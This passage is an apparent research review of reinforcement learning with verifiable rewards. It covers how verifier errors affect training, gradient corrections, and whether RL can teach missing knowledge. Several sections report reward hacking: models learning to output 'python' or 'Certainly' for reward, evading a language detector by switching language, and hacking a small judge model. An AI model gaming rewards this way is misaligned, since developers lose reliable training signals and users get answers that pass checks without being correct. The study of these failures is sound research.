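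Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) studied such errors on a task where they could always compute the right answer. The model adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, with four attempts at each of 64 problems per step. They set the difficulty so that both models started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an error-free verifier.

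The researchers then built faults into the verifier, one at a time. Some runs had random errors. In others, the verifier rejected correct answers containing the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula, accepted wrong answers close to the right one, or accepted any response containing a certain word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 500 new problems:

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
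|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, 50% false positives | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, 50% false negatives | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the model could avoid them. It stopped using the rejected format and then learned the arithmetic. This happened even when the verifier rejected every response that a language detector classed as English. J was close to zero at the start of that run, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead evaded the detector by inserting repetitive English words.

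A model can learn to avoid answers the verifier rejects only if the verifier accepts some alternative. If the verifier rejected every answer in a subject area, the model would receive no useful signal there.

### Why "Certainly" gave a plateau and "python" a collapse

The words "Certainly" and "python" both earned full reward, but rewarding each word also reinforced the way of answering that came with it. Models trained with "Certainly" started with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Models trained with "python" wrote a program they couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number as its output.

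Egashira and colleagues measure this link with the conditional advantage of a pattern. They compute each attempt's advantage from the scores an error-free verifier would give, then average over the attempts that contain the pattern. A positive value means attempts with the pattern are correct more often than others.

They repeated the experiment with OLMo on about 60 three-word phrases, one training run per phrase. These four runs show the main combinations:

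| Rewarded phrase | Share of the base model's attempts | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. A common phrase that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse, while a rare one disappeared before it could do harm. Phrases that accompanied correct answers became more common as those answers did, and caused a plateau even when they were rare at first.

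Later checks are consistent with this explanation. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. When the verifier accepted responses with "python" only half the time, the base models did not learn to exploit the word. The main results held across three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All of these runs used one arithmetic task with faults that the researchers had chosen, so they show that such effects are possible but not how common they are.

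The starting error rate predicted little about how well training went. When the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers by keeping only those on one side of the right answer, the false-positive rate started lower but training turned out worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

### A plateau as a loss of signal

With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Suppose the model is right 65% of the time, and the verifier accepts all of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones. J is then 0.02, and 99.3% of attempts earn reward. Only about 3% of groups of four contain both passes and failures, compared with 81% under an error-free verifier. The problems are still at a useful level of difficulty, but in nearly every group all four attempts pass, so their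 advantages are zero.

Reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task, often ends in the same state as training on a task that is too easy. The training reward is near its maximum, and whether an answer is right no longer affects the update.

Training is harder to recover from a collapse than from a plateau. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an error-free one at regular intervals. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. The steps with the faulty verifier contributed almost no gradient by then, so the occasional accurate steps determined the direction of training. With "python", they needed the error-free verifier on every second step to prevent a collapse. At the 0.6% accuracy that Qwen ended with, only about 2% of groups of four attempts would contain a correct one, so even an error-free verifier would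 rarely have one to reward.

Faults in real verifiers can have similar effects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a model's responses became the words "Thought Process:", which the judging model accepted. In another, by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

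Other false positives stay harmless because the model does not learn to produce them. The review describes an experiment by C. Zhang in which incomplete tests for short Python programs raised the training reward by about eight points. Accuracy on new problems did not change, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The SWE-Gym result could have the same explanation.

### The disagreement over tolerance

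In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report much smaller losses than these collapses would suggest. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, in groups of 16, and scored it by the share of tests it passed on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, the verifier reversed every test result for a whole group with probability p, so J = 1 − 2p. Late in training, the average score was 0.890 without errors. It was less than one point lower at error rates up to 20% and about two points lower at 30%. At 40%, the best score was eight points lower than without errors.

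The number of runs limits the precision of these figures. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the change extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval covers only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold.

Reversing a whole group is also a mild form of error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so if each group is reversed with probability p, the advantages average (1 − 2p) times their correct values over many groups. When all attempts in a group score the same, their advantages stay at zero. Reversing single attempts can create false differences within such a group. With a 10% error rate, a group of 16 failures has an 81% chance of containing at least one false pass. In the experiments at 10%, the best score was 0.891 with reversed groups and 0.864 with reversed attempts,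 compared with 0.900 without errors. The middle figure comes from only two runs.

The researchers also varied the two error rates separately, from 5% to 50% each, in a grid of 25 settings. These are some of the best scores:

| False negatives | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

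The grid cannot show which kind of error is worse. Each setting used the same single random seed, and the verifier applied each error to a whole group. Every attempt fails if only false negatives occur in a group, and every attempt passes if only false positives occur, so the advantages are zero in both cases. If both errors occur, correct attempts fail and incorrect ones pass. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, so any difference between swapped settings comes from chance. Those differences reach 2.6 points, which is larger than many of the effects in the grid.

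With both rates at 50%, J is zero, yet the score of 0.781 is far above the base model's 0.487. The verifier still penalized missing code blocks, and this penalty was never reversed, so some of the improvement at every noise level may come from learning the format.

Results were less reassuring when Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. The score reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. This is consistent with reward hacking, although they trained only once with each judge.

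Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of error. They report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions and still trained Qwen2.5-7B to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. J is −1 on the reversed questions and +1 on the rest, an average of 0.2. Zhu and Kang instead replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, so the verifier rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. The drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

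This explanation accounts for the collapses, but random errors can also hurt training. In the same review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, and El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the theory does not predict full recovery in their experiments. Egashira and colleagues' OLMo model ended 13.5 points lower with 50% random false negatives than without errors.

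That OLMo result also complicates the advice to worry mainly about false positives. If the true pass rate is 90% and the verifier rejects half the correct attempts, about 82% of the attempts marked as failures are correct. These false negatives obscure the rare mistakes, just as false positives obscure rare successes on hard tasks. But Qwen lost slightly more from false positives on the same arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi credit Plesner and colleagues with the advice to put precision first, which means keeping false positives low among accepted attempts. However, Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments cannot support such a preference.

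The review compares the direction of results rather than their size, because the studies used different models and budgets. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, a developer can try to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

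(r − FPR) / J.

If a verifier has a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, the corrected reward is 1.27 for a pass and −0.07 for a failure. The average reward is then 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones. But GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes this shift and rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after GRPO's normalization. The correction also divides by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so a small J makes the updates very noisy.

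The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives a rejected attempt the weight FNR − 1 and an accepted one the weight FNR, or −0.8 and +0.2 in the example. On average, a correct attempt gets 0 and a wrong one −0.75, which is −J. These weights equal the reward minus 0.8, so the formula replaces the group mean with a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline changes the noise and gives zero-variance groups non-zero weights, but it does not change the average gradient, which already pointed in the right direction despite random errors. This may be why the results barely changed when the researchers supplied false-negative rates between 10% and 30% instead of the true 20%.

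The corrections helped in their experiments. In one test, the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in other formats, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training with this verifier and no correction. The average after training was 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. Without a correction, the model got worse even though J was at least 0.35 for every format, further evidence that a positive J does not guarantee progress in practice.

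### Recovering rejected answers

Rule-based checkers in mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected, also depends on how many correct responses the checker accepted. If it had rejected half of all responses and every accepted one was correct, the false-negative rate would be 28%.

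TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks answers that the rule has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, its developers gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per training step, but did not report how many wrong answers it accepts. That number matters most on hard tasks. If 2% of 1,000 attempts are correct, a rule that rejects 20% of correct answers will reject four of them, along with up to 980 wrong answers. A second verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers would recover at most four correct answers and add about ten false passes.

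Cai and colleagues compared several uses of a judging model with the rule alone. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Judging model alone | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
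| Rule, with TinyV rechecking rejections | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rule, with forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

Rechecking alone did worse than the rule for three of the four models, whereas the TinyV paper reported gains. The method in the last row uses TinyV only to estimate the false-negative rate from a sample of rejections, and it improved on the rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

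The corrections do not help with every kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. Only rechecking the references worked. No one has tested either correction on false positives that the model can learn to trigger. Both assume that errors are random, so neither would remove the incentive to use a word such as "python".

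### Gains from random rewards

A rise in test scores does not show that the rewards were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so the average gradient should be zero and the improvement must come from something else.

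Researchers disagree about what that source is. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. They argue that it strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues consider the clipping effect too small to be the source, and they found gains in some stronger models outside the Qwen family.

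Scores can also rise without the model learning any new mathematics. Egashira and colleagues raised their Qwen base model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3% without training, by lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6. A lower temperature makes the model pick unlikely tokens less often. A training update that made the model favour its most likely answers could have a similar effect, whatever the rewards were.

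The gains from random rewards were small or negative for Llama and OLMo2 models, and they largely disappeared on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Results from Qwen2.5-Math on older benchmarks, including two columns in the comparison of corrections above, therefore need particular caution. A run with random rewards under the same settings is a stricter baseline than the base model. Against that baseline, the gain from correct rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 falls from 29.1 points to 7.7.

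## Can reinforcement learning supply knowledge that the base model lacks?

Even a perfect verifier can only score the answers a model gives. If the model does not know the right answer, it must produce that answer by chance before training can reinforce it. How likely this is depends on what the model lacks.

### Three kinds of gap

A model may never have learned a fact. For example, if a software library renamed a function after the developer collected the training text, nothing in the model's parameters favours the new name over other plausible ones.

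A model may also hold a fact but rarely produce it. When asked who designed a little-known building, it may name the right architect once in 200 attempts and a more famous architect in most of the rest. The right name still comes up far more often than it would if the model picked architects at random.

A model may know every fact a task requires and still fail because it lacks a skill, meaning a procedure that applies to many tasks, such as checking whether two cases in a proof overlap. Success at one task can improve a skill for other tasks, whereas learning a fact, such as who designed one building, does not help the model name the designer of another.

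Each of these gaps can produce a pass rate near zero.

### The information in a failed guess

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, one of which is right, and the model assigns each the same probability. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A rejected guess rules out one candidate and raises the probability of each of the others from 0.1% to 0.1001%, which supplies about 0.0014 bits. An accepted guess supplies all 10 bits, but only one attempt in 1,000 is accepted, so the average attempt supplies about 0.011 bits. A supervised training example that contains the answer supplies all 10 bits at once.

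A learner that never repeated a rejected guess would need about 500 guesses on average. GRPO needs about 1,000 because, when every answer in a group is rejected, it does not learn to avoid those answers.

After a lucky guess, the update makes the right answer more likely, and the model may eventually memorise it. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach an unknown fact in principle, but the number of guesses needed rises with the number of candidates. An exact date within a known century has about 36,500 candidates. The next unknown date takes just as many guesses, because learning the first does not narrow it down.

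A weakly held fact takes far fewer attempts to learn. If the model answers correctly 2% of the time, its first correct answer takes about 50 attempts on average instead of 1,000.

### Training a model to recall facts

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning can make such weakly held facts easier to recall. The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a single name or term, without reasoning first. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and SimpleQA, which is by far the hardest. They used GRPO with groups of five answers and went through the training questions eight times, so each model attempted each question 40 times.

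A larger model judged whether each answer matched the reference in meaning. In a sample of 200 answers, it agreed with human annotators on 92% and accepted none of the 80 answers that they rejected. The researchers also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the models could not gain by memorising training answers. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly before and after training:

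| Test questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average gain outside SimpleQA was 10 percentage points. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.6% to 49.6%. The three smaller models gained only 1.4 to 3.7 points on that benchmark when the reward required the exact wording of the reference answer.

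Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers changed scores on Natural Questions by −0.7 to +2.6 points. It would also have taught the models the expected answer format, so learning the format alone is unlikely to explain the gain from reinforcement learning. But on PopQA, supervised fine-tuning raised scores by 4.7 to 6.0 points, compared with 5.3 to 7.9 for reinforcement learning, so the paper's general claim that supervised fine-tuning does not carry over to new questions is too strong.

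To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. They then looked at the Natural Questions items that the model had first answered wrongly when it always chose the most probable next token. Training corrected about 52% of these questions when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times among the 128, about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times, and 6% to 13% even when it had never appeared. The models had not trained on any of these facts, so they must already have held them in some form.

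The pass@k results also indicate that training mainly shifted probability towards right answers that the models already gave occasionally. After training, the models solved as many questions in one or two attempts as they had previously solved in 16 or 32. At 256 attempts, most of the difference between the models before and after training had disappeared.

The most useful training questions were those with no right answer in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data. The researchers trained separate models on equally large subsets and measured how much of the full gain each subset produced:

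| Right answers in 128 attempts before training | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

This is consistent with the arithmetic of guessing, because a question with no success in 128 attempts can still have a pass rate above zero. A question with a pass rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of giving no right answer in 128 attempts, and an 18% chance of giving at least one in the 40 attempts during training. Average rewards on the hardest subset did start very low and then rise. A shorter run might have produced too few of these rare passes for the subset to be so useful.

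On SimpleQA, training changed accuracy by less than one point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards. That explanation is incomplete, because questions with no success in 128 attempts were the most useful in the other collections. Models that became better at recalling facts by training on those collections also gained little on SimpleQA. This suggests that they had never learned most of the facts it tests, although its small training set of 2,000 questions may also have contributed.

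### Rare skills and the training budget

Yang and colleagues could not check which facts had appeared in their models' earlier training data. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by writing all the training text themselves. They trained small models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a locked chest but sometimes jams. In a few games, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. For a lock that rarely changes, switching to the hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice.

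The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player switching at that point, from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO. The models learned to switch in 21 of 30 runs when the rate was one in 23, but in none of the 90 runs at one in 232 or lower. Training also reduced the small probability the model gave to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept reinforcing the key.

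Training failed at one in 232 because the model made too few attempts. With four or eight times as many, the model learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs. The researchers estimate that if the switch were ten times rarer, half the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original number of attempts.

The number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won predicted whether a run would succeed. About 35 such groups gave a 50% chance of success, 10 gave 10% and 80 gave 90%. For the same total number of attempts, training was therefore more likely to succeed with small groups. Nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of four or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method, and the largest model had 85 million parameters.

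In most runs, the model learned to switch tools on either all nine test obstacles or none of them. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Reinforcement learning can thus teach a model to solve a task it has never solved if the same skill works on other tasks, but it can't teach an isolated fact this way.

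### Does training extend what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to look for problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that current training makes models more likely to sample solutions they could already produce, but reduces the range of problems they can solve.

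In a later paper, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) examined which problems a model can no longer solve after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics in three separate runs. On new problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs.

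Zhou then divided a separate set of 3,000 problems by the base model's pass rate. The losses were concentrated on problems with pass rates between about 0.2% and 10%, where pass@256 fell by 39 points. Groups for these problems often contain no correct response to reinforce, and updates from other problems can make the rare correct response even less likely. On problems with lower pass rates, the trained models produced almost no correct responses.

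Much of this loss seems avoidable. In a second version of the training, Zhou replaced the reward update with a penalty for drifting from the base model whenever the base model had failed a problem eight times. Pass@256 on new problems rose to 73.0%, above the base model's score. The number of lost problems with pass rates between 0.2% and 10% fell from 654 to 91. These counts need some caution because another table lists only 201 lost problems across all pass rates, with no explanation for the difference.

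Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of a trained model's choices account for its gain. Training with GRPO had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They had the base model write each response, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

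The replaced tokens were more than stylistic cues. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain, but inserting "Wait" by fixed rules made the model worse. Another test used sampling to favour responses to which the base model already assigned high probability. If training did nothing more than this, the method should have reproduced the gain, but it brought no consistent improvement on the AIME problems. It may have failed partly because the sampling procedure worked poorly on long responses, which more often ended in repetition or without an answer.

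With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one over the base model is less certain. The result shows that a trained model can make useful choices even when its own pass@256 is no better than the base model's, but not that training created solutions the base model could never produce.

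*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) claims to have extended models' reasoning ability beyond that of their base models. The researchers trained five models in three rounds. At the start of each round, the model attempted each problem up to 256 times to identify the problems it solved rarely or never. A stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers used the solutions for supervised fine-tuning before running GRPO. Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

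Across the five models, the trained versions solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts. Chance would turn some rarely solved problems from unsolved to solved, but it would also do the reverse, and the trained models failed only 38 problems that the base models had solved. The improvement is therefore real, but its source is unclear because the study has no model trained on the written solutions alone. Without one, their effect cannot be separated from that of reinforcement learning.

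The starting scores also look low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 20.3% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. If a length limit or answer format lowered the scores, part of the gain could come from overcoming that obstacle. The single-attempt results are also uncertain because the trained Qwen2.5-7B scores 63.9% on MATH-500 in one table and 46.1% in another.

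### Limits of pass@k

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a pass rate as high as 1.16%, as Cai and colleagues calculate at a 95% confidence level. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of appearing unsolvable in 256 attempts. If it did, and training then raised the pass rate to 3%, the problem would almost certainly count as newly solved, although the base model could already solve it occasionally.

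Raising k, the number of attempts per problem, does not settle whether a model can solve a problem. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Anyone claiming that a model can solve a problem therefore needs to state how many attempts it had and how they were sampled.

Lucky guesses matter more as k grows. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random each time would have a 23% chance of hitting the right answer in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Guessing may also favour base models, because their answers vary more. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 16 attempts at a problem contained 9.4 different final answers on average before training and 8.0 afterwards.

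Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one response with sound reasoning. Among the hardest AIME problems, five of six did, after they excluded one unclear case. Lucky guesses therefore explain few of the successes they checked, but the AIME sample is very small. Programming problems are a safer check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

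Pass@k therefore cannot show that a solution was absent from the base model. To show that, researchers need to control the training text, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did. These points don't undermine the finding that ordinary training often leaves pass@256 unchanged or lowers it.

### Remedies for missing knowledge

Hints and partial solutions can help a model use what it already knows, but a missing fact has to come from outside the model. A developer can add it through further pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, or let the model look it up during the attempt. The studies above do not compare these methods on the same missing facts, so the evidence for each is indirect.

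Further pretraining continues the model's original training on text that contains the missing material. It suits large bodies of knowledge, such as the manual for a new version of a software library, because nobody has to write questions about each fact. The key-and-hammer experiment supports adding the material before reinforcement learning, since how often the switch appeared in the training games largely determined whether the models could learn it later. A single mention may not be enough, because how often a fact appears in training text affects how well a model knows it (Kandpal and colleagues, cited by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues).

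Supervised fine-tuning is more direct than reinforcement learning when the developer knows which facts are missing. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it quickly raised accuracy on the training questions from Natural Questions but brought little improvement on new ones. This is expected for missing facts, which the developer has to supply one by one. Training on worked solutions can help more with a missing skill, because the same method applies to other problems. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems a model solved, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested. Cai and colleagues used only a few dozen such solutions per round, partly because training on many can make a model forget earlier abilities.

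A model with access to search or documents does not need to store the fact. If a function has been renamed, the model can find the new name in the current manual. Success then depends on whether the model searches, reads and applies what it finds. Attempts can differ in all three, which can give reinforcement learning both successful and failed attempts to compare. This is the most practical choice for facts that change often, but it works only if the documents are also available when people use the model.

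The model must also rely on the document when its memory disagrees. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite studies in which models resisted mixed evidence or trusted the supplied text too much. In their own game, reinforcement learning improved a similar decision about when to stop relying on the key. It closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible play when the base model already switched often enough for training to reinforce switching.

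## What helps when every attempt fails?

A model may know every fact and skill that a task requires and still fail every attempt, because it has to get many steps right in the same attempt. If a task has n necessary steps, and the model gets each one right with probability s regardless of the others, its pass rate is s^n. For a task with fifty steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Pass rate | Groups of eight with at least one pass |
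|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 0.01% |

When the model gets each step right 90% of the time, about 24 of every 25 groups still contain no passing attempt. Although the task is valid and the model can do each part of it, the task gives GRPO almost as little signal as an impossible one.

Real steps are not independent. A model that notices and corrects half of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 90% to 95%, which increases the pass rate on a 50-step task about fifteenfold. A mistake that makes later steps harder lowers the pass rate.

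The formula suggests two ways to raise the pass rate. A developer can make each step more reliable by training the model on easier tasks that use the same steps. Raising reliability from 90% to 91% per step multiplies the pass rate by 1.74. The developer can also supply part of the solution, so the model has fewer steps to get right. With the first 25 steps supplied, the pass rate at 90% per step rises from 0.5% to 7.2%.

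### Finding a path in a star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compared several remedies on a path-finding task with adjustable difficulty. The task uses a star graph, which has chains of nodes branching out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections between nodes and gives the central node and the last node of one branch. The model has to write out the path between those two nodes, which requires no outside knowledge. The hard version has ten branches of length ten (10×10).

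The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never earned a reward on these graphs during training. If it could follow a branch to the end without error, it would be right a tenth of the time by choosing branches at random. That it never succeeded suggests it could not yet reliably follow branches of length ten.

The researchers tried four training methods on the 10×10 graphs alone, and all four stayed at zero:

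- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, used five attempts per graph. All of them failed, so every advantage was zero.
- VinePPO scores individual steps. It samples three continuations from the point before a step and three from the point after it, and credits the step with the change in their success rate. Every continuation failed, so the change was always zero.
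- Progress rewards work in a similar way, except that a different model, called the prover, writes the continuations. The first prover was based on the untrained model and never succeeded either.
- Best-of-N training rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which is meant to encourage varied attempts. When nearly everything fails, this method puts very large weights on the failures. The model was pushed away from its own responses until it repeated the same characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model prevented this, but the model still solved nothing.

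VinePPO and progress rewards depend on some continuation succeeding, so they still need a first success. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried the progress-reward method with two provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps received a non-zero score with the first prover, and about 60% with the second, but the model still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repetition. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step that helps a capable prover finish may not help a model that cannot continue from there.

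The two step-scoring methods ran for about five times as long as the others, so they had a fair chance to start learning. All four methods also learned to solve graphs with three branches of length three, where the model's initial success rate was about 20%. This makes a simple programming error less likely, though the researchers had to implement some of the methods themselves because no official code was available. Their best-of-N training also failed on graphs with five branches of length five, which Dr. GRPO could learn to solve.

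### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then returned to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training set, mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Result on new 10×10 graphs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Learned to solve them | Solved both sizes |
| Two branches of length five | No success | Often explored only two branches before answering |
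| Five branches of length two | No success | Looked up the answer in the list of connections, without backtracking |
| All three kinds | Learned to solve them | Solved every kind, with training reward reaching 1.0 |

Each unsuccessful mixture allowed a shortcut. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model didn't need to search systematically through many, and when their branches had length two, it could find the answer in the list without following a chain. In both runs the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Graphs with five branches of length five require the same procedure as the hard ones, which is to follow a branch, go back and try the next.

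The first of the two capable provers had trained only on graphs with five branches of length five, yet it solved about 65% of the 10×10 graphs. Most of the ability therefore transferred before the prover had earned any reward on the hard graphs.

The gradient shows how this can happen. For a small training step, an update on an easier task changes the logarithm of the hard task's pass rate by about

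η ∇p_easy · g_pass,

where η is the learning rate, ∇p_easy is the gradient of the easier task's pass rate and g_pass is the average direction of the hard task's passing responses. The dot product is positive if the two directions broadly agree. Each step then raises the hard task's pass rate by some percentage, even if no attempt at it has ever passed. A pass rate of one in a million has to grow 10,000-fold to reach 1%, which repeated percentage gains can achieve and a few lucky successes cannot. If the dot product is negative, the same updates make a rare success rarer.

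The experiment tested one small model on one artificial task, and a program can generate smaller versions of that task at will. Including every available difficulty worked here, and it saves a developer from guessing which difficulty is right. It is less clear whether this works for mathematics.

### When easy problems hinder hard ones

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that mixing in easy mathematics problems slowed progress on hard ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts at each. They set a generous limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt because a short limit cuts off correct responses and makes problems look harder than they are.

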